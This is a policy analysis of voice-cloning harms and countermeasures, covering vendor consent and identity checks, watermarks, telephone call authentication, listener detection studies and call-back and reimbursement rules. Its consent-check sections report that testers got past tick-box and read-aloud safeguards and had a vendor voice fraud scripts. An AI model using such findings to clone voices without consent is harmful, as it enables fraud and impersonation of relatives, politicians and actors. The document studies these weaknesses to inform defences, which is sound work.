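Kroll and colleagues have the opposite worry. They argue that many current approaches to AI safety confuse safety with better functionality and end up "laundering responsibility for safety" to front-line developers or users. Executives decide what to release and how quickly, but an engineer has to make the filter work, and a customer has to notice when it fails. On this view, concentrating on the model leaves safety to the people in and around the company who have the least power over its decisions, instead of holding the company to account.

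The New Hampshire case partly supports the point about consumers, because teaching voters to recognise fake voices would have been an obvious but inadequate response. The three voters in the lawsuit did recognise the voice as fake, yet the League of Women Voters still had to correct the message and the former party chair's evening was still ruined. But the case is poor evidence that a focus on models leads people to that response, since the investigators concentrated on the calls.

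*Lehrman v. Lovo* is a better test of the part about developers. If Lovo had made its engineers responsible for checking the two voices before release, an engineer who received the recordings from a colleague might not have known what the buyers had told the actors.

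## Interventions at developers and vendors

A point of intervention is the place in a sociotechnical system that a measure changes. Developers and vendors are an obvious one because they control a speech generator before anyone else can use it. Useful criteria for judging a measure at any point are coverage, reach, switching and cost.

Coverage means the pathways to harm that a measure interrupts. If customers had to prove that they owned the voices they cloned, fraudsters would find it harder to imitate a victim's grandchild, but a hoaxer could still phone in a bomb threat in a stock voice. Reach means whether anyone can influence the responsible entity beforehand or hold it to account afterwards. A company that sells clones of an actor's voice has an address and a bank account, whereas most deployers who intended harm in the incidents that Hutiri and colleagues coded were anonymous.

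Switching is how easily someone who runs into the measure can use another tool instead. Cost is what honest users lose, and people who can no longer speak have the most to lose. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes a young patient who lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. Her doctors restored her voice with a speech generator, using audio from a video recorded for a school project. Any measure that would have stopped them needs a good justification.

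### Matching the measure to the pathway

Hutiri and colleagues sort their recommendations by how the harm arises. They offer most as ideas for further work and report no tests of any of them.

| How harm arises | Who is usually responsible | Suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment without intent to harm | Well-meaning product teams in legitimate organisations | Product review and approval; transparency and disclosure |
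| Deployment to harm | Anonymous people using commercial or open-source tools | More technical friction; models with one default voice; tighter access control |
| Creation | Businesses pursuing profit | Certification of training data; opt-outs; other means of accountability; collective action by the people affected |

Product review is cheap, and objections can easily reach the people who need to hear them because those people work for the company. A reviewer could have asked Amazon's team how a grieving customer might react to a dead relative's voice. Review could also have helped the actor whose video game contract ruled out AI, if someone had been required to check the contract before the developers synthesised anything. But review covers only harms that a company would rather avoid, and it can do little if the reviewers can't stop a release.

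Certification also depends on willing companies. A scheme such as Fairly Trained, which Hutiri and colleagues mention, lets a developer show that it obtained its training data with permission. A developer that used recordings without permission won't apply, so certification would matter most if audiobook publishers and game studios refused to buy from anyone without it. Opt-outs put the work on the actor, who has to know that a recording might be used for training. Lehrman and Sage, who say that Lovo's buyers lied to them about the purpose of their recordings, would have had no reason to opt out.

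Voice actors could act collectively to limit the length of audition samples. An actor who refuses alone to send a long sample may lose the job to one who agrees, but if most actors refused, clients would have to accept shorter samples. This might be the most useful recommendation for voice actors. It would not help a grandmother targeted by a phone fraudster, because she has no dealings with him before he calls.

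The suggestions for countering deliberate misuse are the hardest to assess. Hutiri and colleagues don't expect to reach anonymous offenders directly, so they focus on the vendors and open-source projects whose tools make voice cloning easy.

### Consent checks

A consent check requires evidence that the owner of a voice has agreed to have it cloned. In the weakest version, the customer ticks a box. In a stronger one, the vendor displays a phrase for the speaker to read aloud, and software compares the words with the phrase and the voice with the sample to be cloned. The software may also look for signs that a person is speaking live.

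The best-known test is *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which the American non-profit Consumer Reports published in March 2025. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Brookman's (2025) testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, the researchers chose free or cheap products with a range of safeguards and tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio. The table combines his account with NBC Miami's.

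| Vendor | Consent check | Result | Details needed for an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box or similar statement | Researchers cloned the voice | More than a name and email address |
| Lovo | A ticked box or similar statement | Researchers cloned the voice | Name, email address or both |
| PlayHT | A ticked box or similar statement | Researchers cloned the voice | Name, email address or both |
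| Speechify | A ticked box or similar statement | Researchers cloned the voice | Name, email address or both |
| Resemble AI | A phrase recorded live | The check did not hold | More than a name and email address |
| Descript | A spoken consent statement | The check was "somewhat effective" | Name, email address or both |

Consumer Reports' main finding was that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps. According to NBC Miami, the researchers also got past Resemble AI's check easily, so only Descript's offered much resistance. The study tested six products with one colleague's voice, which is too little to estimate an industry-wide failure rate. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds that the study relied partly on companies' self-reports and that some companies did not respond. These limits hardly affect the result for the four vendors that used a tick-box, because anyone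 can tick the box regardless of whose voice they are cloning.

No one has repeated the whole comparison, but the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) comes close to retesting one vendor, Speechify. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested Speechify and then prepared the complaint for the Federal Trade Commission and the state attorneys general. By then, Speechify displayed a script for the speaker to read as well as a box to tick, but neither stopped the students from cloning voices, including that of a public figure who had not licensed it. They also had a clone of Joe Biden's voice deliver the New Hampshire robocall's message, more than two years after the original calls.

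The complaint is a draft by advocates who want regulators to act, not a regulator's finding, and it omits the number of attempts and the proportion that failed. Still, the comparison with 2025 is discouraging, because Speechify appears to have added a step to its consent procedure without making the procedure work.

The students argue that such a step is also deceptive, because customers will reasonably take it as proof that the company prevents unauthorised cloning. A bank with the same false belief might feel less pressure to replace its voice login, so an ineffective consent check could be worse than none.

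A working consent check would stop many impersonations, including those of relatives, bosses and politicians, as long as the offender used that vendor. It would protect voice actors much less. Someone can consent to a clone without consenting to everything it is later used to say, and an actor who signed a broad contract in 2020 might well have read out a consent phrase too. For those cases, the vendor would need to record what the speaker agreed to and for how long.

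Requiring speakers to read a phrase aloud mainly disadvantages people with unusual speech. The patient with the brain tumour could have agreed to the clone, but she might not have been able to read out a phrase in the voice she had lost. A speech recogniser that handles an accent poorly may reject a speaker who has read every word correctly. People with dyslexia may also struggle with an unfamiliar script. This is a particular problem for Speechify, because its founder started it to help people with dyslexia, including himself.

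Consumer Reports suggests that vendors consider supervising voice cloning instead of leaving customers to do it themselves, which could help people whom the automatic check shuts out. A member of staff could accept a doctor's letter or a patient's written consent, and could ask questions if a customer seemed odd. This would be slower and more expensive than a web form, so a vendor would probably need to keep the automatic check for most customers and offer the supervised service to the rest.

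### Limited release

A developer can also decide who gets to use a model. OpenAI did this with Voice Engine, a model it first developed in late 2022 that needs 15 seconds of someone's speech to imitate them. In November 2023 OpenAI gave outside developers access to six preset voices, each based on a short recording by a professional actor. Customers could have any text spoken but could not add a voice of their own, which is close to Hutiri and colleagues' idea of a model with one default voice.

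In March 2024 OpenAI announced that it had been testing custom voices with a small group of partners and would not release the feature widely. The partners had to obtain informed consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not build products that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how the partners used the model.

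OpenAI kept roughly this policy for some time, withholding voice cloning from nearly everybody, but later began selling it to selected customers with a consent check. More than a year after the announcement, BGR noted that Voice Engine was still unreleased, and OpenAI restricted a newer text-to-speech model to artificial preset voices. By December 2025, some of the company's models supported custom voices, according to OpenAI's notes on that month's versions. In August 2026, OpenAI's instructions limited the feature to "eligible customers", who had to go through the sales team and supply a recording of the speaker reading a set consent phrase. The September instructions kept this limit for voices made from recordings.

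Limited release does well on reach, because OpenAI knows who its customers are and has contracts with them. Coverage is good too, at least for harms that require a copied voice. But the 2024 announcement gives no figures for attempted misuse, so it doesn't show how often the restrictions stopped anyone.

The serious weakness of OpenAI's policy is that anyone it turned away could use another vendor. When OpenAI made its announcement, several start-ups already sold voice cloning, some of it open to the public (Fortune, 2024). The policy probably did more to keep OpenAI's own model from being used in fraud than to reduce the total number of frauds.

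OpenAI's restrictions also shut out honest users. One partner, Livox, makes communication devices for people with disabilities, and used Voice Engine to give people who cannot speak a voice of their own in several languages. Another was the hospital institute whose doctors treated the patient with the tumour. A similar patient at a hospital outside the programme could not use Voice Engine, and the ban on letting individuals create voices meant that she couldn't do it for herself either. She could have gone to the same start-ups as the fraudsters, so OpenAI's restraint did less harm to patients like her, and prevented less fraud, than it might seem.

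### Identity checks

Vendors can check who the customer is (an identity check) and whose voice it is (a consent check). In the 2025 comparison, a vendor with a stronger check of one kind did not necessarily have a stronger check of the other. Descript had the best consent check but asked for very little information about the customer, while ElevenLabs asked for more information but accepted a statement as proof of consent.

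Consumer Reports recommends that vendors collect a credit card number along with a name and email address, so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio to a customer. This would mostly help after the harm has occurred, by making it easier to reach deployers, many of whom are protected by anonymity. It might also discourage people who have a job or a reputation to lose, but professional fraudsters can use stolen cards.

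According to the Consumer Federation of America, Speechify required only an email address to open an account in 2026 and did not check the customer's name. Its cheapest plan with cloning cost $19 a month. A paid plan at least creates a payment record, but the students found that the paywall did not reliably prevent free accounts from accessing cloned voices.

For honest users, the financial cost is modest and the loss of privacy is somewhat greater. A patient would have to trust the vendor with her name, her payment details and a copy of her voice, and a thief who stole all three could do a lot of harm with them. Some people, including many teenagers, also have no credit card.

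### Blocked voices and blocked scripts

In 2024 OpenAI proposed a "no-go voice list" to prevent clones that sound too much like prominent people. Consumer Reports recommended something similar a year later. The vendor turns each new sample into a speaker embedding, a set of numbers that describes a voice, and compares it with the embeddings of everyone on the list. If any match is close enough, the vendor refuses to make the clone.

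A list of voices that customers may not clone works much better for public figures than for ordinary people. Suppose that an honest customer's voice has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly matching any one voice on the list, and that the matches are independent. With 1,000 politicians and celebrities on the list, the vendor would turn away about 1 percent of honest customers. With a million ordinary people on it, the average customer would match ten of them by chance, and the vendor would turn away almost everyone. Requiring a closer match would reduce false matches but let through more of the clones that the list is meant to stop. A list of a million voices would also attract thieves.

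A list of famous voices protects people whom newspapers already watch closely but leaves out the general public, the biggest group of victims in Sharma and colleagues' collection. The list is still worth having, because one fake of a president can reach thousands of voters. The students' Biden clone suggests that Speechify had no working list in 2026.

Consumer Reports also wants vendors to block scripts that contain phrases common in scams. The students tested for such blocking with texts based on known frauds, including an unpaid delivery fee, a boss who needs gift cards, a call from the tax office and a granddaughter who needs $5,000 for bail. Speechify generated speech for all of them. In the bail script, the granddaughter asks for a bank transfer and begs her grandmother not to tell the parents, so a filter could reasonably have flagged it.

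A short line such as "Grandma, I've had an accident" gives a filter much less information, and blocking it might stop a patient from asking for help. Vendors could limit this harm by having a person review suspicious scripts and by exempting customers who have shown that they need the voice to communicate.

### Watermarks

A speech watermark is a faint pattern that software adds to the sound. People are not supposed to hear it, but a matching detector can find it. Hutiri and colleagues mention WavMark and AudioSeal as promising. AudioSeal is designed to find the marked parts of a recording, which would help if someone had inserted a few synthetic words into a genuine speech. Some watermarks can also carry a short code, which a vendor could link to an account.

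Legal duties to label synthetic audio make watermarking the measure most likely to spread. But a watermark helps only if someone between the fraudster and the victim runs the right detector and acts on the result, because it doesn't prevent the fraudster from cloning a voice or placing the call. A social media company could run a detector before recommending a video, but a grandmother who hears what sounds like her grandson crying on the phone has neither the software nor the time to check.

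Watermarks are more useful for finding out afterwards who was responsible. In the New Hampshire case, a code linked to the magician's account might have identified him within days if the vendor had checked his identity. Watermarks and identity checks are therefore more useful together than separately.

For either purpose, the mark has to survive changes to the recording. A telephone network discards the highest and lowest frequencies and compresses the rest, and a messaging app may compress a clip again each time someone forwards it. An offender may also try to remove the mark. Hutiri and colleagues do not say how often either system's marks survive. The systems date from 2023 and 2024, and before relying on one, a vendor should want results from real telephone calls, with deliberate attempts at removal. Consumer Reports sensibly asks vendors to keep updating their methods as research progresses,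 because a watermark that is hard to remove now may become easy to remove within a year.

A detector can also wrongly find a watermark in a genuine recording, giving a politician caught saying something disgraceful technical evidence that the recording is fake. The absence of a watermark does not prove that a recording is real, because the speech may have come from a generator that adds no watermark or from a human mimic.

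Consumer Reports also recommends that each vendor provide a tool for recognising its own audio. Such a tool helps a journalist who already suspects a particular vendor. Without a shared detector, anyone else would have to try each vendor's tool in turn, and even if none recognised the audio, it could still have come from an open model.

Honest users lose little from an inaudible watermark. The main risk is that others will use it carelessly. For example, if a telephone company blocked every watermarked call, it would cut off people who speak through a cloned voice.

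### Protective changes to recordings

AntiFake, a system published in 2023, makes small changes to a recording that an offender might use to clone the speaker's voice. The speaker runs a video's sound through the software before posting it. A person should still recognise the voice, but a cloning model should produce a poor likeness. The method relies on models and human listeners using different features of the sound, so a change that is minor to a listener can have a large effect on a model.

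This is the only measure in this group that doesn't need a vendor's cooperation. If it works on a given model, it works whether the offender rents that model from a company or runs it on a laptop, which gives it a clear advantage when offenders switch from one to the other. It also needs no information about the offender.

The software can't protect recordings that are already online, and many people have years of them. It also doesn't help someone whose voice a scammer records during a phone call, or an actor whose client needs a clean file. Some actors worry that beeps in an audition sample would lose them the job, and they would worry about any other change that degrades the sound.

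Timing also favours the offender. The speaker has to choose the alterations before publishing, and they stay the same while the recording is online. Cloning models keep changing, and an offender can save a protected recording until a model can copy it well. AntiFake's results against the models of 2023 are weak evidence about how it performs against those of 2026, many of which use a different design. New tests could show that a protection works against current models, but they can't establish that it will work against future ones.

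Altering recordings to prevent cloning also has a drawback that a healthy person would easily overlook. The doctors who restored their patient's voice relied on a school video that nobody had made for that purpose. If software had altered the only copy to prevent cloning, the doctors might not have been able to use it either. Anyone who uses such protection should keep an unaltered copy somewhere private.

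### Whether open models make vendor safeguards pointless

Critics of vendor safeguards can argue that anyone a vendor turns away will download an open model instead. Consent checks, identity checks and blocklists run on the vendor's servers, so they don't affect someone who doesn't use the vendor's service. On this view, the safeguards inconvenience narrators and patients without stopping offenders.

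There is a strong argument that vendors can't stop voice cloning fraud, and developers of open models have fewer options than vendors do. A vendor can tighten its rules at any time, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the important decision for an open model comes before release. The developer can release the model with a single default voice, as Hutiri and colleagues suggest, although users may be able to add others by retraining it.

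How much the argument matters in practice depends on which tools offenders use, and the evidence on this is poor. Brookman told the senators that in the "vast majority" of the deepfake and AI fraud cases he described, offenders had used commercially available tools, many of them free or cheap, instead of building their own. That is plausible, but he gave no count. His statement also doesn't quite settle which tools offenders use, because those who download an open model haven't built their own tool either.

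The tool is known in only a few cases. The magician in New Hampshire used ElevenLabs, and so did the trolls who made clones of voice actors' voices read out the actors' home addresses. These examples show that some offenders use vendors even when they have alternatives, but not what proportion do. Vendors keep records and their products may be easier to recognise, so investigators are more likely to identify a well-known company's tool than a model that someone ran at home. The known cases therefore probably exaggerate the vendors' share.

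Even a good estimate of that share would not be enough, since some people would switch tools and others would give up. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who want to make a harmful clone, 80 are casual and would make one call each, and 20 are determined and would make 50 each. Vendors then introduce safeguards that work. Sixty of the casual offenders give up, and the other 40 people switch to an open model.

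| | Before the safeguards | After the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 100 | 40 |
| Calls by casual offenders | 80 | 20 |
| Calls by determined offenders | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All calls | 1,080 | 1,020 |

Suppose an intervention reduces the number of offenders by 60 percent but the number of fraudulent calls by less than 6 percent. A vendor could truthfully call this a success, while a fraud investigator could truthfully say it made almost no difference. Such a gap will appear whenever the offenders who give up are the ones who made the fewest calls.

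Casual offenders matter more in harassment than in organised fraud. Organised fraud depends on volume, and its perpetrators have good reason to learn a new tool or pay someone who has. Kaspersky's report of an underground market in fakes suggests that some already pay. Harassers may have less reason to do either. The athletic director in Maryland allegedly wanted one recording of one principal, and a troll may want a few minutes' amusement. If each of the 80 casual callers had chosen a different colleague or classmate, the safeguards would have spared 60 people.

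An offender who has to switch to a free, open model may also get a worse result. The one by Clark and colleagues made more word errors than ElevenLabs, especially on recordings made outside a studio, as most clips from social media accounts are. This difference could disappear with the next release.

Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, takes a similar position. In an interview with Claburn for The Register, she accepted that open-source cloning complicates matters but thought it still worth pressing companies to do better. This seems right for measures that place little burden on honest users, such as a working consent check with an alternative for people who can't speak. Refusing cloning to everyone is harder to defend, because it would deprive the patients of their voices while barely hindering determined offenders.

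OpenAI implicitly accepted this limit in its 2024 announcement. While withholding its own model, it also urged banks to phase out voice logins, a change that would protect customers whichever generator a thief used.

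## Interventions where a voice is carried, heard and acted on

A synthetic voice has no effect until it reaches somebody. It may first travel over a telephone network or social media platform, and then a listener or institution has to act on it. Measures at these points can work regardless of which generator made the voice, and some also work against human mimics.

### What a telephone company certifies

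American telephone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to make it harder for callers to display a number that isn't theirs. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a digitally signed message containing the calling number, its own name and a grade. The company that delivers the call checks the signature with a public key, and can then use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

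The grade, called an attestation, shows how much the signing company claims to know about its customer. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposes writing the three grades into the agency's rules instead of relying on an industry standard, and describes them as follows.

| Grade | What the signing company claims |
|---|---|
| A | It put the call onto the network, can identify its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number |
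| B | It put the call onto the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the link to the number |
| C | It cannot meet the conditions for A or B, for example because the call came from abroad |

None of the grades covers the voice or whether the caller is telling the truth. A fraudster who rents a number in his own name and calls in the voice of someone's grandson is entitled to an A, because the number is his. The system is meant to counter frauds in which a false number supports the false voice, as in the New Hampshire robocalls.

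It failed in that case too. According to the FCC, Lingo gave 3,978 of the calls an A because it accepted its customer's assurance about the numbers without checking.

### How much the grades are worth

A good grade makes a call somewhat less suspicious. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) draws on data from hundreds of telephone companies that use TransNexus' robocall-prevention products. Robocalls made up 1.6 percent of calls with an A, 3.8 percent with a B and 7.8 percent with a C, compared with 3.2 percent of all calls. But the ten companies with the highest proportion of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71 percent of the calls they signed. The American Bankers Association and others reported 12,900 calls to the FCC that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of these calls had an A or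 a B.

These figures probably miss much of the fraud that uses cloned voices. Robocalls are automated and usually made in bulk, but a fraudster who phones one grandmother and talks to her live may look like an ordinary customer.

Many calls also arrive without a signature. The system works only on networks that use internet protocols, and a call that passes through older equipment can lose its signature. In August 2026, 54.8 percent of calls in the TransNexus data arrived signed, the highest share the company had seen. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026) cites figures from TNS, which sells call-analysis services, showing that companies signed 85 percent of traffic between the largest American carriers in 2025 but only 17.5 percent between smaller ones. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025) raises the suspicion that some companies send calls through older equipment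 to hide who signed them.

This is the strategic behaviour that de Bruijn and Herder expected of actors in a network. An FCC notice (2025) gives another example, in which robocallers got around the protections by using internet telephone companies with direct access to numbers. The companies in the middle also have interests. One firm told the FCC that carriers earn money from the volume of traffic, "not traffic integrity". In one case described to the FCC, carriers kept accepting calls from a provider after repeated traces had identified it as a source of scams.

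The companies that carry most illegal calls may be few enough to make enforcement practical. The FCC had 10,872 providers in its database in April 2026, but ZipDX, a conference-call company that studies robocalls, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls it analysed. Removing even a few could help a great deal, at least until they came back under other names, but removal has proved difficult. The *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026), from STI-GA, the industry body that governs the system, describes a review that identified 52 providers for possible removal but led to only a few removals. One problem was that a provider could let one registration lapse and continue under another, perhaps in its owner's name.

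The FCC proposes that every company check the owners, finances and record of any provider it accepts calls from. It also asks whether ten business days is long enough for the governing body to review evidence against a provider. Such a limit would help against persistent offenders, but a ten-day review would be too slow to stop a campaign like the one in New Hampshire, which was over in a day.

Stricter use of the grades could hurt honest callers. Convo, which provides video relay calls for Deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls might get a C and that other companies might then block them or mark them as spam.

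### What platforms can do with more time

A platform can examine a recording before most of its audience hears it, which a telephone company usually can't do with a call. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, note that most software for detecting fakes does not work on calls in real time. A platform has time to run such software on a video that stays online for weeks, and it can stop recommending a suspicious clip while someone checks it.

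Platform rules have not always covered audio. When the fake recording of a Slovak party leader circulated in September 2023, Meta's policy on manipulated media applied only to video. Meta extended its labels to AI-generated audio in 2024, but the labels rely largely on technical markers in the file and on the person posting it to disclose that it is AI-generated. Someone trying to swing an election can use a generator that adds no marker and choose not to disclose it.

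Removal has a similar weakness, because copies of a fake can remain on other accounts and platforms and in private messages. If a platform labels only some fakes, people may put more trust in the ones it misses.

Reports from users are a poor substitute for either measure. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which college students' judgements of real and fake speech varied when the material had political connotations. If a platform removed whatever its users reported, its removals might therefore reflect their dislike of a politician rather than whether the speech was fake.

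### Whether listeners can tell

If neither the vendor nor the carrier stops a fake voice, the listener has to judge whether it is real. Three recent experiments show roughly how well people do this with unfamiliar voices.

Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people. One group of listeners heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some voices were synthetic. Another group classified single clips as real or AI-generated. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played British listeners 40 human voices and clones of the same 40 people, each made from about four minutes of speech. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) used the openings of scam calls, read by two American men and two stock synthetic voices.

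| Experiment | Listeners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, same speaker or not | 304 | The median listener heard a clone and its original as one person 83% of the time, against 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for two similar-sounding people |
| Barrington and colleagues, real or AI | 300 | Listeners identified 60.8% of clones and 67.4% of real voices correctly |
| Lavan and colleagues, human or AI | 50 | Listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human |
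| Lavan and colleagues, repeated with stock AI voices added | 50 | Listeners labelled 70% of clones, 72% of real voices and 39% of stock AI voices as human |
| Bhatti and colleagues, human or AI | 22 | Listeners gave a correct answer 37.5% of the time |

The last result looks worse than guessing partly because Bhatti and colleagues counted "unsure" answers as wrong, so 50 percent is not a fair standard for chance. Their better-supported finding is that listeners could barely tell human and synthetic voices apart. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips.

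*VIPBench* (2026), a larger study, found clones less convincing as copies of a particular person. It collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners, who heard a clone and its source as the same speaker about 59 percent of the time. They heard real recordings of two different people as the same speaker 26 percent of the time. Barrington and colleagues found a rate of 83 percent for clones, and the difference between the studies may come from the tools used or from how similar the other voices were, so no single rate describes how often clones fool people.

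None of these experiments reproduces a mother hearing her son cry on the telephone. She knows his voice, which might help her notice a bad clone, but fear might make her listen less critically. The recordings were also unlike real calls. Barrington and colleagues' clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners judged longer clips and unscripted speech more accurately. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from both kinds of recording. A telephone line would remove some of the sound's detail, probably making a clone harder to detect.

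Even the better results would be of little use in daily life, because most calls are genuine. Suppose that people receive 10,000 calls in a relative's voice, of which 100 use a clone, and that they judge them as accurately as the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' second experiment. They would suspect 61 of the 100 clones but also about 3,200 real relatives, so fewer than 2 in 100 of their suspicions would be correct. People who experienced this would soon start to ignore their suspicions or distrust their relatives.

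### Training and warnings

Short training in listening seems to help little. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, tested 30 Mandarin speakers on sentences spoken by three people and by clones of their voices. The listeners then heard about 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI" and took a second test with new sentences. They were poor at telling the voices apart before the training and only minimally better after it. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* describes a 2023 experiment in which listeners spotted about 73 percent of fakes, and hearing examples first improved this only slightly.

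After the training in Yang and colleagues' experiment, listeners' brain activity differed between human and synthetic speech within a fraction of a second, even though their answers had barely improved. Longer training with feedback might teach people to use the difference their brains detected, but they would have to be retrained if the next generation of models removed it.

General training in computer security did not help either. In Bhatti and colleagues' experiment, the nine of 22 listeners who had taken part in a security awareness programme got an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong, against 10 for the whole group. The sample is tiny, but the listeners' explanations suggest why old advice fails. Many took an "um", a pause or a stumble as a sign of a real person, but the researchers had written the same stumbles into the scripts for both the human and the generated voices.

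Warnings that fakes are now very good may make people doubt genuine voices without making them much better at spotting false ones. Lavan and colleagues found that listeners labelled 81 percent of the human recordings as human when the other voices were fairly obvious stock ones. When the others were clones, a different group labelled only 62 percent of the same recordings as human.

Suspicion is also not enough to stop a payment. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often went along with scam calls while saying they were suspicious. A more useful warning would tell people what to do, such as to hang up and call the relative on a number they already have. That advice doesn't require anyone to detect a fake voice by ear, and it works equally well against a human mimic.

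### Voice logins

A voice login replaces the human listener with software. The customer records a voiceprint, and the system admits later callers whose voices match it closely enough. An institution can require a closer match, but this will also shut out more genuine customers who have a cold or are calling from a noisy street. Clones are especially hard to screen out because developers train cloning models to match the copied voice as closely as possible.

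In March 2023 a journalist at Guardian Australia showed how little protection this gave at Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian social security benefits. He cloned his own voice from about four minutes of audio, then used the clone and his customer reference number to get into his account by telephone. The reference number was a weak second check because it appears on letters that other people might see.

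The main change since then is that thieves need only seconds of audio to clone a voice, instead of minutes. An agency that still uses a voice login can't fix the problem by measuring the match more carefully, because a good clone and a slightly hoarse customer may get the same score.

Replacing the login with something a recording can't supply, such as approval on a registered phone, removes this pathway whatever happens to speech generators. The change is harder on some honest users than others, such as blind customers or people without smartphones, who may have relied on the voice login. An agency could keep the voice login for requests of little use to a thief, such as hearing the date of the next payment, and ask for further proof of identity before anyone changes a bank account. Staff would still need another way to identify people who can't use the new method, and thieves will try to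 exploit that too.

### Call-back rules

Under a call-back rule, an employee who receives a payment instruction by telephone must hang up and ring the supposed sender on a number already on file. In the British energy company's case, such a call would have reached the real chief executive before the company sent the money.

Calling back works because a fraudster who displays somebody else's number normally can't control who answers it. In the New Hampshire case, voters who rang the number in the recording reached the former party chair, not the people behind the calls. The employee still needs to look up the number separately, because a fraudster may display or dictate one he controls.

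The rule fails if people make exceptions for urgent requests, because fraudsters will claim urgency. A company needs to decide beforehand what happens when the boss doesn't answer, and perhaps name a second person who can confirm the order. It also has to accept that some genuine suppliers will be paid late. Executives can help by never punishing anyone for calling them back, because employees who expect to be shouted at will avoid checking.

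Families can follow the same rule informally, but it works less well for them because a grandson may not pick up, and the caller may have already said that his phone broke in the accident. The family member can instead call another relative or ask a question that only the grandson could answer, but it is hard to remember to do this when frightened.

### Checks on emergency calls

An emergency operator can't hang up and wait for confirmation, because a real caller could die in the meantime. Telephone companies can't filter much either, because under the rules the FCC describes, they may not block a call to 911, the American emergency number, unless they know without doubt that it is unlawful. Even if operators could see a call's attestation, they would learn little from a missing one, because almost half of all calls arrive unsigned.

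Dispatchers can avoid most of this conflict by checking a report and sending help at the same time. While officers are on their way to a school, a second operator can ring its office and ask whether anyone has seen a gunman or found a bomb. If the staff have noticed nothing, the officers still go, but they know before they arrive that the report may be false. In 2018 Seattle's police began letting residents who feared swatting register that concern with their address, so that dispatchers could pass it on. This can help people who have reason to expect a hoax, such as those who stream video games for a living, but not someone picked at random, who will not have registered.

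Training the public to recognise synthetic voices would not protect victims of swatting, who, as Hutiri and colleagues point out, do not interact with the speech generator. Their safety depends on what the operator and the officers do, including how the officers behave at the door when they know that a report is doubtful.

### The British reimbursement rule

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer. The rule covers transfers between UK accounts by individuals, very small businesses and small charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. A firm can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves.

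The more original part of the rule is that it makes the receiving firm pay half. A fraudster needs an account to collect the money, and before the rule the bank that provided it often bore little of the loss. That bank now has a reason to look more closely at new customers and at accounts that suddenly receive large transfers. This holds whether the victim heard a cloned voice, a human mimic or no voice at all.

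Early figures from the Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, showed firms returning most of the money lost in the cases it covers. That is good evidence that losses have moved from customers to firms, but weaker evidence that fraud has fallen. Many large banks had been reimbursing victims under a voluntary code since 2019, and banks were adding other checks at the same time, so simply comparing the years before and after the rule can't isolate its effect. Fraudsters may also have moved to card payments or foreign accounts, which the rule doesn't cover. It would not have covered the energy company's payment, because the money went abroad and exceeded the limit.

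Customers may become careless if they expect a refund, as critics worry, but most would still rather not spend a week wondering whether their bank will accept a claim. The distress of having believed that a grandchild was in danger also remains after the money comes back.

### The points of intervention compared

An invented example makes it easier to compare measures at different points. Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 attempts to defraud people with cloned voices. Of these, 60 percent produce a usable clone (6,000), 80 percent of the clones reach the victim in a call (4,800), 10 percent of those victims believe the voice (480), and 30 percent of the believers pay $5,000 each (144). The total loss is $720,000.

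| Measure | Average number of payments | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | $720,000 | None |
| Vendors halve the number of usable clones | 72 | $360,000 | 50% |
| The same, but half of those blocked switch to another tool and succeed | 108 | $540,000 | 25% |
| A call-back rule stops 70% of payments | 43.2 | $216,000 | 70% |
| The same, but fraudsters double their attempts | 86.4 | $432,000 | 40% |
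| The vendor block with switching, and the call-back rule without extra attempts | 32.4 | $162,000 | 77.5% |

Halving the number of clones, deliveries, believers or payers would save the same $360,000, so the choice of stage can't rest on arithmetic alone. A stage is a good place to intervene if someone can change it a lot and fraudsters can't easily make up the difference. The experiments suggest that training listeners would barely change the 10 percent who believe the voice, while a company can forbid unconfirmed payments.

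A measure's value also depends on which other measures are in place. The vendor block with switching saves $180,000 on its own, but only $54,000 once the call-back rule is working. It still removes a quarter of the remaining loss, so a vendor could accurately quote either figure.

Whether attempts would double depends on what they cost. An average attempt brings in $72 without the call-back rule and $21.60 with it. A gang that spends $40 of labour on each call would lose money under the rule and might give up, but one whose software makes calls for a few cents would carry on, and could restore its old income by making a little over three times as many. Bhatti and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which an automated system combining a language model, a synthetic voice and a telephone connection persuaded people to reveal sensitive information. Cheap generators therefore weaken measures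 applied after a voice is generated, even if each voice is no more convincing than before.

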